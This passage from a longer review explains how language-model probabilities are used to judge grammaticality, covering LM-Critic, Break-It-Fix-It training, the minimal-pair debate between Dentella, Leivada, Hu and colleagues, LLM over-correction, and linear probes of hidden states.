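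| My sister play the chess | Insert a word | −33.4 |

"My sister plays chess" has the highest log-probability, −20.0, so the program rejects the original. It would accept "My sister plays chess" as long as nothing in that sentence's own sample scored higher. But it would reject "My sister played chess", which is also grammatical, if that sentence's log-probability were −20.8 and a word edit changed "played" to "plays".

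A sample of edits can also leave out the correction. This 20-character sentence has about 1,100 possible character edits, and only two make it grammatical. If all are equally likely to be sampled, 100 character edits will include neither correction more than 80% of the time. Word edits are more likely to include a correction because they resemble mistakes people make.

The code that Yasunaga and colleagues published includes an example in which GPT-2 gives "I like apple." a log-probability of −22.333 and its neighbour "I like apples." −19.570. The neighbour is about 16 times as probable, so the program labels the first sentence bad and the second good.

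### How often the verdicts are right

For the evaluation, Yasunaga and colleagues took about 600 faulty sentences with human corrections from Wikipedia, Yahoo Answers and English essays, many of them by learners. The sentences in these pairs are closer in meaning than those in most pairs linguists construct, because whoever corrected each sentence was trying to say what the writer meant. GPT-2 gave the corrected sentence a higher probability than the faulty one in 94.7% of pairs.

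They then judged every sentence on its own and measured the results with F0.5, a score that combines precision and recall. For the verdict "bad", precision P is the share of rejected sentences that are ungrammatical, and recall R is the share of ungrammatical sentences that the program rejects. The score is

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

which gives precision more weight than recall. The verdict "good" gets its own score in the same way, and both run from 0 to 100.

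An absolute threshold, set at the average probability of all the sentences, scored 54.3 for bad sentences and 56.0 for good ones. Half the sentences were bad, so a program that rejected every sentence would have scored 55.6 for bad sentences, which makes the threshold practically useless. A better threshold would probably have helped only a little, judging by those that Leivada and colleagues found. LM-Critic, with GPT-2 and 100 edits, scored 71.1 for bad sentences and 69.7 for good ones, and classified about 70% of the sentences correctly.

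That is still far below 94.7%. The pair comparison is easier because a human has already supplied the correction and the good sentence has to outscore only one alternative. LM-Critic has to find the correction by chance, and a good sentence has to outscore up to a hundred alternatives.

### Edits that change the meaning

Yasunaga and colleagues tried three sets of edits, each with GPT-2 and a sample of 100.

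| Edits | Good sentences accepted | Bad sentences rejected | F0.5, good | F0.5, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters only | 90.1% | 36.8% | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| Characters and all word edits | 10.2% | 95.5% | 32.2 | 56.7 |
| Characters and word edits chosen to keep the meaning | 75.5% | 65.1% | 69.7 | 71.1 |

With character edits alone, the program missed most errors. It could not repair "She bought car", for example, because adding "a" and a space takes two edits.

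Adding all the word edits instead made the program reject nearly every sentence, including nine out of ten good ones. Some of these edits changed the meaning, for instance by inserting or deleting "not". Such an edit can turn one grammatical sentence into another, and the comparison then depends on which message is more common. If a sample contains nine other grammatical sentences with messages about as common as the original's, the original will have the highest probability only about one time in ten.

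Yasunaga and colleagues then removed the word edits that could change the meaning, keeping the language model, the test sentences and the number of edits the same. The program now accepted 75.5% of good sentences, up from 10.2%, and 34.9% of bad sentences, up from 4.5%. The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from about 6 percentage points to about 41.

This is more direct evidence for holding meaning fixed than LM-Critic's lead over the threshold, because LM-Critic and the threshold differ in more than one way. It does not completely isolate the effect of meaning, since deleting a word also shortens the sentence, which tends to raise its probability whatever happens to the meaning. Still, a neighbourhood test that let the meaning vary did much worse than the threshold on good sentences and only slightly better on bad ones.

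Larger samples made the program stricter, because an extra edit can only turn an acceptance into a rejection. With 400 edits instead of 100, it rejected 74.0% of bad sentences but accepted only 68.7% of good ones. The F0.5 for good sentences rose by about two points, and the F0.5 for bad sentences hardly changed.

Larger versions of GPT-2 did not help either, and LM-Critic's scores changed by no more than a point. The smallest version already ranked the correction above the faulty sentence in 94.7% of the pairs, and the largest, with 1.6 billion parameters, did so in 96.0%. A larger model doesn't change which edits the program draws, and it still gives common messages higher probabilities than rare ones.

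### Where the test goes wrong

LM-Critic accepts a bad sentence either because the sampled edits don't include the correction or because GPT-2 gives the correction a lower probability. In most of the pairs that GPT-2 ranked wrongly, the human editor had only added commas or quotation marks. One editor put a comma before "and is set to premiere", and another put quotation marks around the title of the Bob Marley album *Uprising*. In another pair, the editor changed "city centre" to the American "city center". The unedited versions break no rule of grammar, so these errors are due more to the labels than to GPT-2.

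The false alarms are more serious. GPT-2 gave "they tour with such acts as Green Day" a higher probability than the original "they toured", and "either the state boards" a higher one than "either the state board". The edited sentences are as grammatical as the originals but mean different things. Yasunaga and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their method, because changing a single letter can alter tense or number.

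An ungrammatical neighbour can also cause LM-Critic to reject a grammatical sentence. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", so LM-Critic will reject "The moons emerge" if the sampled edits include "The moon emerge". Removing edits that produce a different grammatical sentence would not prevent this error.

LM-Critic's edits also cannot correct some errors. Correcting "Which is John fixing bikes?" requires moving a word, and none of the edits does that. Sentences with several separate errors are less of a problem, because correcting any one error should raise the probability.

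Research on detecting text written by language models suggests why false alarms are common. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a second model rewrite short stretches of a passage, then subtracted the average log-probability of the rewritten versions from that of the original. The difference was usually larger for machine-written passages than for news articles by people. Mitchell and colleagues explain that small rewrites of human text may be more or less probable than the original, whereas a model's own text tends to lie near a local peak of probability.

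Any fluent alternative in the sample may get a higher probability than the sentence a person wrote. LM-Critic works as well as it does because most of its edits introduce misspellings and other errors instead of producing fluent rewrites.

### Training an error corrector

Yasunaga and colleagues trained their corrector without paying people to correct sentences. They used Break-It-Fix-It, a procedure that Yasunaga and Liang had developed for repairing computer programs. A compiler can reliably check whether a repair to program code is valid. Ordinary language has no such tool, so they used LM-Critic instead.

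The procedure starts with a simple corrector, or "fixer", trained on nine million sentence pairs in which rules had damaged correct sentences. It also needs a large collection of unlabelled sentences, which LM-Critic sorts into good and bad. One round has four steps:

1. The fixer corrects the bad sentences, and the program keeps each pair whose corrected version LM-Critic accepts.
2. A second model, the "breaker", learns from these pairs how to turn good sentences into bad ones with realistic mistakes.
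3. The breaker damages the good sentences, and the program keeps each pair whose damaged version LM-Critic rejects.
4. A new fixer trains on the pairs from steps 1 and 3.

For correction, precision is the share of the fixer's edits that match those of human annotators, and recall is the share of the annotators' edits that the fixer makes. One round on ten million sentences from Yahoo Answers and Wikipedia raised F0.5 by an average of 7.7 points across four benchmarks. Without LM-Critic's checks, the same procedure raised it by only about 0.6 points, so nearly all the improvement came from the checks, not the extra data.

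The judge helped this much even though it was only 70% accurate. Yasunaga and colleagues conjecture that any judge better than random guessing would improve the training pairs. False alarms also do little harm, because the program has ten million sentences to draw on and can discard many good pairs without running short. The benefit was much smaller for GECToR, a strong corrector already trained on a million human-labelled pairs. Its F0.5 rose by 0.5 on each of two benchmarks.

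### What later researchers did with the idea

Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Grammatical Error Correction Rivaling Supervised Methods*, kept Break-It-Fix-It but replaced LM-Critic with a classifier trained on the fixer's most confident outputs. The training labels mark a sentence as grammatical if the fixer leaves it unchanged, so they improve as the fixer does. On a new mixture of 600 good and 600 bad sentences, the classifier's F0.5 was 78.8 for good sentences and 80.6 for bad ones, compared with 65.4 and 66.5 for LM-Critic.

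Cao and colleagues' best fixer scored 75.4 on the test set of BEA-2019, a standard benchmark of English essays, compared with 61.6 for the one trained with LM-Critic. Most of that difference came from using a much larger network, and with one of the same size their lead was 2.2 points. They also point out that LM-Critic's lists of word edits came from sentences that people had corrected by hand, so the method used some labelled data. The fixer trained with LM-Critic made needless changes, such as turning "within the family" into "within the families". LM-Critic's own false alarms often involve the same kind of change, so the fixer may have learned it from them.

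*Improving Seq2Seq Grammatical Error Correction via Decoding Interventions* (2023) also uses a language model's probabilities, but inside the corrector. Each possible next word gets a penalty of 1 − p, where p is the probability GPT-2 assigns to that word given the preceding words. GPT-2 never receives the input sentence, so the corrector has to preserve the original meaning. A word with a probability of 0.01 gets a penalty of 0.99 whether it is wrong or merely unusual, so the penalty alone cannot distinguish errors from rare messages.

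Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction*, came closer to LM-Critic. Their program looks for the most probable intended sentence y behind the typed sentence x, using

p(x, y) = p(x | y) × p(y)

A language model supplies p(y), and p(x | y) is the chance that somebody who meant y would type x. This has the same form as Hu and colleagues' account of messages and errors.

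LM-Critic rejects a sentence if any neighbour is even slightly more probable. Zhou and colleagues' formula instead lowers a candidate's score for each character it changes. In their data, 96.2% of typed characters were correct and 2.3% were wrong characters with the same pronunciation. The formula therefore favours replacing a character with one that sounds the same only if this makes the sentence more than about 42 times as probable. For characters that only sound similar, the factor is about 120.

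Even this did not always protect a rare message. Two Chinese cities have names written "Suzhou" in the Latin alphabet. After "Xiaoming wants to go to", the language model gave the famous one a probability of 0.0039 and the lesser-known one 0.000003, a ratio of 1,300, so the program replaced the lesser-known city with the famous one, although the original sentence was correct.

To fix this, Zhou and colleagues multiplied the logarithm of p(x | y) by 1 + H, where H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the language model spreads its probability over possible next words. When many continuations are plausible, as they are for the name of a destination, H is larger and a change must raise the sentence's probability by more to be accepted. At the maximum, the factors of 42 and 120 become their squares, roughly 1,750 and 14,000, and either is large enough to keep the lesser-known city from being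 replaced. With the model Qwen1.5, the full method scored between 46 and 82 on five collections, on a measure of how well it corrected whole sentences, compared with 34 to 59 for a chat version of the model prompted with a few examples.

Later work also uses models like the breaker. *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 2 models, or training them further, to add realistic errors to correct sentences. The resulting pairs help train correctors for languages with few human-corrected texts.

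### Error correction in 2026

Most current systems use a large language model to generate the corrected sentence instead of comparing sentence probabilities. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) describes fine-tuning on corrected sentences as the mainstream approach. Prompting now performs nearly as well on the BEA-2019 test set.

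| System | Year | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, prompted | 2021 | 47.6 |
| Fixer trained with LM-Critic, no labelled pairs | 2021 | 61.6 |
| GECToR with LM-Critic, labelled pairs | 2021 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 2023 | 59.1 |
| Cao and colleagues, no labelled pairs | 2023 | 75.4 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 2025 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro, simple prompt | 2026 | about 56.5 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro, best prompt | 2026 | 78.3 |

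The Gemini results come from Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*. They caution that commercial models may have been trained on the benchmark's public training and development sentences, which could have inflated the scores.

The simple prompt scores low mainly because models over-correct, changing text that was already correct. When asked only to fix errors, they also replace words with synonyms and polish the style. This resembles LM-Critic's false alarms, in which it rejects a grammatical sentence because another grammatical sentence is more probable. But a model that writes its own corrections has far more alternatives than a hundred small edits.

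Karpo and Chernodub's best prompt for Gemini lists what to correct and what to leave alone. They found that giving a model many unrelated sentences at once made it change fewer of them. With an earlier version of the prompt, Gemini left 33.8% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 50.5% when it received 120 together. With larger batches, a model's edits were more precise but missed more errors, so the best batch size for Gemini was 15.

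Goto and colleagues reduce over-correction by asking the same model for eight corrections of a sentence and keeping only the edits that appear in most of them. They reason that a missing article has few possible repairs, while stylistic changes vary from one attempt to the next. On BEA-2019, this raised the F0.5 of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 56.3 to 68.7. *Encode Errors* (2026) instead picks the examples in the prompt according to the errors they contain. In one test on Romanian, this cut false corrections from 1,603 to 1,153.

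## What a lower probability within a pair does and does not show

Minimal-pair benchmarks and LM-Critic both depend on errors lowering a sentence's probability. Errors usually do lower it, but linguists disagree about whether this shows that a language model has learned any grammar. Much of the recent dispute grew out of an experiment in which researchers asked models about grammar instead of measuring sentence probabilities.

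### Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" about 80 sentences, ten for each of eight points of grammar. Half of the sentences were grammatical. Each model was asked about every sentence ten times, in random order, for a total of 800 answers per model.

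The table shows the results. The acceptance rates follow from the accuracies and the shares of "yes" answers that Dentella and colleagues report.

| Model | Correct answers | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 82% | 68% |

Overall, the models did only slightly better than guessing, and about 75% of their answers were "yes". When a model was given a sentence again, it reversed its previous answer about one time in five. These reversals do not explain the low accuracy, because counting only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence raised the share of "yes" answers to 85%.

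Eighty native speakers answered the same question about the same sentences. They did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones, and their answers became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were not sensitive to the errors and had not learned the relevant rules.

### The same material in pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, retested the two davinci models by comparing sentence probabilities instead of asking the models questions. They paired each sentence with one that used matching words and differed only in the point of grammar being tested. On seven of the eight points, the grammatical sentence had the higher probability in all or nearly all of the pairs. These scores are rough because each point had only about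 ten pairs.

The exception was sentences with a clause inside a clause inside a clause. "The letter the clerk the manager hired vanished" is ungrammatical because it lacks a verb such as "wrote", but readers easily overlook the gap. People judged these sentences correctly 47.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The lower a sentence's surprisal was relative to its partner's, the more often people also accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models. Much of this agreement follows from the ranking alone. Grammatical sentences usually have lower surprisal than their partners and high acceptance rates, and ungrammatical sentences show the reverse. These two clusters produce a strong correlation even if the size of the difference in surprisal carries no information.

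Hu, Mahowald and colleagues also questioned the original comparison with people. Some of the labels are debatable, since 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which was labelled ungrammatical. People also had to press one of two keys, while the models could answer freely. When the team gave the models the same two-way choice, only text-davinci-002 kept its bias towards "yes". Both davinci models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which Dentella and colleagues had not tested, agreed with the labels more often than people did.

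Leivada and colleagues checked the raw replies and found odd ones, such as "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which had counted as a "C" for "correct". They accept that the newer models did better but note that the test sentences were online by then, which may have influenced the results.

The two davinci models therefore ranked nearly every pair correctly on most points of grammar, yet could hardly say which sentences were grammatical.

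### The double-standards objection

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) argue in *Reply to Hu et al* that using different standards for people and models overestimates the models. People had to judge each sentence right or wrong on its own, while a model only had to rank two sentences. In their longer article, Leivada and colleagues add that a model that needs a comparison to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones differs from people, who don't need one. Even with the best single cut-off, the davinci models' probabilities classified sentences only about as accurately as their answers to the direct question.

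The closest human counterpart to a sentence's probability is how often people produce the sentence, not whether they judge it grammatical. Suppose a linguist recorded everything the 80 participants said and wrote for a year and labeled as ungrammatical any sentence that none of them had produced. Nearly all of the grammatical test sentences would be classed as ungrammatical, including those that every participant accepted, but nobody would conclude that the participants did not know English.

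In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) point out that human data have the same problem. Word frequency, length, memory limits and plausibility affect reading times, comprehension and even judgments of grammaticality. Researchers who study people therefore also compare closely matched sentences, so testing language models on minimal pairs does not give them special treatment.

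Hu and colleagues argue more generally that a fair test must suit the system it tests. They borrow an example from the researcher Andrew Lampinen, that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Dentella and colleagues had anticipated this kind of defence and warned that if critics may reject any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no evidence could refute the claim that models have human-like language abilities.

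Models can fail minimal pairs, as those that Wang and colleagues tested often did on questions that grammar forbids. Passing shows that an error lowers the probability of a sentence when the message stays the same, but not that a model can judge a single sentence as people do. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues concluded that language models have "strong and human-like grammatical generalization capabilities", but rankings within pairs are not enough on their own to support the word "human-like".

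### Why a direct question can underestimate a model

Hu and colleagues observe that a model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could learn as much about sentence structure as any other model, but could not answer the question that Dentella and colleagues asked. A model may therefore answer wrongly because of the question, not because it has failed to learn something about sentences.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) measures how much a model's next-word probabilities differ from its answers to questions about the next word. For example, one can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. One can also quote the same words in a question, ask which word is most likely to come next, and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers.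 If the model could report its predictions perfectly, the two methods would give identical results.

"Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models" (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares prompting with direct probability measurement in six models, from one with 80 million parameters to text-davinci-003. The grammar tests used 735 minimal pairs. Some prompts presented a single sentence and asked whether it was a good sentence of English, and others presented both sentences of a pair and asked which was better. Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences generally gave more accurate results than either kind of question.

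The result for single sentences is open to the double-standards objection, because the probabilities were used only to rank two sentences, while the answers were used to classify each one. The questions about pairs avoid this problem because both methods compare the same two sentences, and the probabilities were still more accurate. Every model that had answered better than chance on single sentences also answered more accurately when shown both. The correlation between the two methods generally weakened as the task and the question became less like predicting the next word.

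Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a direct question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge. They tested only three styles of question and gave the models no worked examples, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes the related argument that the extra demands of answering a question can hide what small models have learned. Leivada and colleagues object that judging a sentence is extremely easy for people. It is, but that is a poor guide to how hard the task is for a small model trained only to predict the next word.

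Reasoning aloud does not always help models compare two sentences. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that they typically begin by paraphrasing or translating the sentences, which often removes the feature that makes one ungrammatical.

### Direct questions to newer models

Recent models answer much better. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested three of them on 348 BLiMP pairs that had each been judged by about 20 people. In one version of the task, the models chose between the two sentences. In the other, they rated each sentence from 1 to 5, with its partner in a different batch. The table shows how often each model preferred the sentence that most of the human judges chose. For the human rows, Tang and Qu compared one judge, or the majority of five, with the remaining judges.

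| Judge | Choosing between two sentences | Rating each sentence separately |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 81.2% |
| One person | 86.9% | |
| Five people | 93.4% | |

All three models did worse when they rated each sentence without seeing the other one in its pair. Part of the drop may come from ties, since Tang and Qu count a pair as disagreeing with its label if both sentences get the same rating. Rating the sentences separately comes closer to what Leivada and colleagues ask for but still falls short, because the score depends on which of the two ratings is higher. A model whose ratings simply followed sentence probability could also do fairly well.

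Despite the high agreement overall, the models often differed from people on the 19 pairs where at most half of the people had chosen the sentence that BLiMP labels acceptable. When choosing between the two sentences, the models rejected the labeled one in only 9% to 20% of these cases, while a single person did so in 47%. The models mostly agreed with BLiMP's labels, which are usually right. BLiMP has also been public since 2019, so the models may have seen its sentences during training.

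Tang and Qu then scored ten smaller open-weight models by sentence probability, on BLiMP and a similar benchmark in Quebec French. Among pairs where people had supported the label, the smaller models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower when Gemini's separate ratings did not favour the labelled sentence than when they did. Some pairs are difficult for people and models alike, and accuracy was also 13.7 points lower on pairs that a single person got wrong. The larger gap for Gemini suggests that ratings and probabilities, even from different models, share some errors that people do not make.

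### Cold beer, water cold, cold tears and cold laptops

The critics also argue that if many things besides bad grammar can lower a sentence's probability, a lower probability is not evidence of bad grammar in particular. This objection does not depend on how people judge sentences.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, using 50 ordinary sentences and four altered versions of each. Two of their items begin "John was craving" and "Last week we found out that Dan was gifted".

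| Version | John | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | a glass of cold water | a luxurious car |
| Less frequent phrase | a glass of cold beer | a luxurious yacht |
| Ungrammatical | a glass of water cold | a car luxurious |
| Pragmatically odd | a glass of cold tears | a luxurious denture |
| Semantically odd | a glass of cold laptops | a luxurious toothache |

The pragmatically odd versions describe something strange but conceivable, such as drinking tears. The semantically odd ones combine words whose meanings do not fit together, such as "drink" and "laptop". The researchers reasoned that if probability is a good proxy for grammaticality, the ungrammatical version should raise surprisal the most.

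They calculated how much higher surprisal was for each version than for the ordinary sentence in eight models, controlling for word frequency and length. The less frequent phrases made no significant difference, but all three kinds of violation raised surprisal sharply. The table shows how much more the odd versions raised it than the ungrammatical one did. They define surprisal using base-2 logarithms, so each additional unit of surprisal halves the probability.

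| Model | Pragmatically odd | Semantically odd |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | −0.19 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.54 | 3.72 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.59 | 3.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 3.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 | 2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1.27 | 3.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.96 | 3.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.25 | 4.75 |

Semantic oddity raised surprisal more than bad word order did in all eight models, making the sentence a further 5 to 27 times less probable. The effect of pragmatic oddity differed significantly from that of bad word order only in the DeepSeek model. The other seven results do not show that the two effects are equal, because the estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct runs from −0.25 to 2.78.

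Leivada, Montero and colleagues conclude that ungrammaticality does not produce a distinct pattern of surprisal, and that differences in probability alone are not enough to determine what a model has learned about syntax.

### Two readings of the same result

Hu and colleagues' account of messages and errors implies that odd but grammatical sentences should be improbable. "A glass of cold laptops" contains no error, but its probability is low because hardly anyone wants to say it. Somebody who writes "a glass of water cold" is presumably trying to say "a glass of cold water", so the message is the same and only the error lowers the probability.

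Suppose that swapping the adjective and noun makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, and that the messages about tears and laptops are 1,000 and 10,000 times rarer than the one about water. (These figures are invented.)

| Ending | Probability of the message, relative to "cold water" | Effect of the error | Rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold beer | 1 | none | 0 |
| water cold | 1 | 1/1,000 | 10.0 |
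| cold tears | 1/1,000 | none | 10.0 |
| cold laptops | 1/10,000 | none | 13.3 |

The hypothetical model produces the same pattern as the experiment, even though it penalises the error heavily. A larger rise for "cold laptops" means only that the message is rarer than the error, not that the model is insensitive to word order.

However, nobody measured how common the messages were, so the account could have explained almost any ranking of the three violations, and the experiment does little to confirm it. A better test would also include "a glass of laptops cold". If the effect of an error does not depend on the message, putting "cold" after the noun should raise surprisal by about as much for laptops as for water.

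The critics are still right that a rise in surprisal does not show what caused it. In the invented example, "water cold" and "cold tears" both raise surprisal by 10.0, so nobody could tell from these numbers alone which ending was ungrammatical. To attribute such a rise to an error, a researcher must already know from a human speaker that the sentences in the pair share a message and differ only in grammar. Minimal pairs can therefore test whether a model responds to a known error, but they cannot identify errors that nobody has labelled.

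Leivada, Montero and colleagues compare using probabilities to judge grammaticality with using people's faces to judge whether a dish is too salty. A look of disgust does not prove that the dish is too salty, because too much oregano could also cause it. But if two dishes differ only in salt and a taster consistently grimaces only at the saltier one, the taster can evidently detect salt. Likewise, if a model consistently gives the ungrammatical sentence in well-matched minimal pairs a lower probability, it can evidently detect the difference in grammaticality.

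A lower probability for the ungrammatical sentence in a pair does not show how the model detects the difference. Leivada and colleagues suggest that grammatical sentences may be more probable just because they are more common in the training text. This could be nearly the whole explanation for "water cold", since even a model that counted pairs of neighbouring words would find "cold water" far more often. Researchers can make this explanation less likely by separating the words that depend on each other. Futrell and Mahowald note that a model that processes fewer than five words at a time cannot choose correctly between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", because its window does not include "keys". Adding more words between "keys" and the verb rules out models with longer windows.

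The word-order items also have some weaknesses. Adjectives usually follow nouns in Spanish, and Leivada, Montero and colleagues acknowledge that training text in other languages may have lowered the surprisal these multilingual models assign to the swapped order. "Water cold" can also be grammatical in English, as in "She drank the water cold". The experiment covers only one kind of syntactic error, and others might raise surprisal by more or less.

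### Pairs that differ only in plausibility

Researchers also use paired sentences to study what models have learned about the world. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models released between 2018 and 2023 on 1,215 pairs, each with a plausible sentence and a less plausible one. Both sentences in a pair were grammatical, and in many pairs they contained exactly the same words, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

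The models almost always gave a possible event a higher probability than an impossible one. When both events were possible but one was unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they gave the likelier event the higher probability less consistently, though still more often than chance. This is expected if probability depends on the message, because the two messages about the nanny should be closer in probability than the two about the laptop.

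These results look more favourable than those of Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, whose models sometimes gave impossible events a higher probability than possible ones. The difference probably comes from the test sentences. When both versions contain the same words, a model cannot give the impossible one a higher probability just because its words often appear together.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) found in *Shades of Zero* that language model probabilities differ even between kinds of events that never happen. They wrote 70 beginnings, such as "baking a cake inside", and completed each in ways that made the event probable ("an oven"), improbable ("an airfryer"), impossible ("a freezer") or inconceivable ("a sigh"). People rated the likelihood of impossible and inconceivable events near zero, with no significant difference between them. The probabilities from five GPT-2 and Llama 3 models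 clearly separated all four categories.

The completions are all noun phrases, so the sentence structure stays the same while the probability falls. But not every linguist would call "baking a cake inside a sigh" fully grammatical, because some theories treat the kinds of noun a word can combine with as part of syntax. On such a theory, "a glass of cold laptops" also breaks a grammatical rule, and its high surprisal would be weaker evidence that meaning affects models' probabilities more than grammar does.

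In all these experiments, the researchers choose how the two sentences in a pair differ, and that choice determines what the difference in probability can measure. Kauf and colleagues keep grammar constant within each pair, so their results are about plausibility. BLiMP is designed to test grammar, so the two sentences in each of its pairs are meant to be equally plausible.

### Are likelihood and grammaticality the same thing to a model?

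Katzir (2023) argues in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. People can recognise that a sentence is unlikely but correct, or likely but incorrect, but Katzir holds that a model cannot, because any judgement it makes rests on likelihood.

Katzir gave GPT-4 the beginning "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. GPT-4 chose "are", which does not agree with "duck". "Destroys" agrees, but it is an unexpected action for a little duck.

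This comparison is a poor test of what the model's probabilities reveal about agreement, because the two words continue the sentence with different messages. "Is" and "are" would be a fairer pair. But Katzir's point is that people don't need a fairer pair, because they can choose "destroys" even though it is odd, while GPT-4 did not choose it in April 2023.

Katzir says that future models may do better on such examples without changing the underlying point. Whether that is right depends on what "likelihood" means. A language model produces every answer from the probabilities of possible next words, so in that sense all its judgments rest on likelihood. But the probability of the answer "correct" after a question about a sentence is not the probability of the sentence itself. The answer's probability can depend on anything the model has computed about the sentence, which may include whether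 the verb agrees with its subject.

The results for GPT-4 suggest that the two probabilities need not rise and fall together. If its answers had followed sentence probability, they should have been about as accurate as a cut-off, which classified at most 61% of sentences correctly in the models that Leivada and colleagues examined. But GPT-4's answers matched the labels of single sentences more often than people's did. This evidence is weaker because the test sentences were already online.

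Katzir also holds that the distinction between competence (knowledge of a language) and performance (the use of that knowledge under limits of time and memory) applies to people but not to language models. A person who misreads a sentence with several nested clauses may get it right with more time, but Katzir argues that more time does not help a model, so its mistakes directly reflect its competence. Hu and Levy disagree and propose treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. They also note that models can sometimes correct an error after seeing examples or writing out their reasoning.

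Futrell and Mahowald are more optimistic than Katzir and argue that controlled comparisons can reveal grammatical structure in a model. In their view, language models are not a complete theory of language, but they do show that a system can learn complicated grammatical patterns from text.

*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a commentary on their article, replies that human language works fundamentally differently from models that analyse strings of words by probability. That objection is about whether models can explain human language, and it would stand even if a model ranked every minimal pair correctly.

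Katzir's claim that language models do not distinguish likelihood from grammaticality is easier to test. If it is right, nothing inside a model should track grammaticality once sentence probability is accounted for. Researchers have begun to test this by training probes on models' internal activations.

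## Reading grammaticality from a model's internal states

Before a language model produces probabilities, it passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for the token, called the token's hidden state. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers. The hidden state of a sentence's last token, usually a full stop, can depend on every word before it, so it may hold information about the whole sentence.

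A sentence's probability reflects both how rare its message is and how much any errors lower the probability, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. A model's hidden state could represent the two separately. In the simplest case, one number in it would track log P(m) and another would track the effect of errors. A test could then use only the second number to judge single sentences, with one cut-off for the whole language. If Katzir is right that models do not distinguish grammatical from likely, no combination of the numbers in the hidden state should make such a test possible.

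### How a linear probe works

A linear probe gives each number in the hidden state a weight and adds up the results. The language model itself stays unchanged. For a hidden state h, a logistic probe calculates

P(grammatical | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is the list of weights, w · h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training starts from sentences with known labels and looks for the w and b that minimise

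−(1/N) Σ log P(correct label of sentence i) + α|w|²

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its N training sentences, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To judge a new sentence, one runs it through the language model and applies the probe to the last token's hidden state, classifying the sentence as grammatical if the result is above 0.5.

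A mass-mean probe needs no such search. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced it to study how models represent true and false statements. For grammaticality, let μ₁ be the average hidden state of the grammatical training sentences and μ₀ that of the ungrammatical ones. Then

θ = μ₁ − μ₀ and P(grammatical | h) = σ(θ · h)

Researchers first subtract the overall average from every hidden state, so that the cut-off falls at θ · h = 0. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 0.5) for grammatical sentences and (−1, −0.5) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ is (2, 1). A new sentence with the state (0.4, −0.3) scores 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the probe classifies it as grammatical.

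The two methods can produce different directions from the same data. If the second number also varied a lot with a sentence's topic, a logistic probe would tend to give it little weight, because it would not reliably predict the label. The basic mass-mean probe would still give it a weight of 1, because it uses only the averages. Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can therefore miss the direction in which a model represents a property, even when it classifies well.

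### Training on damaged sentences

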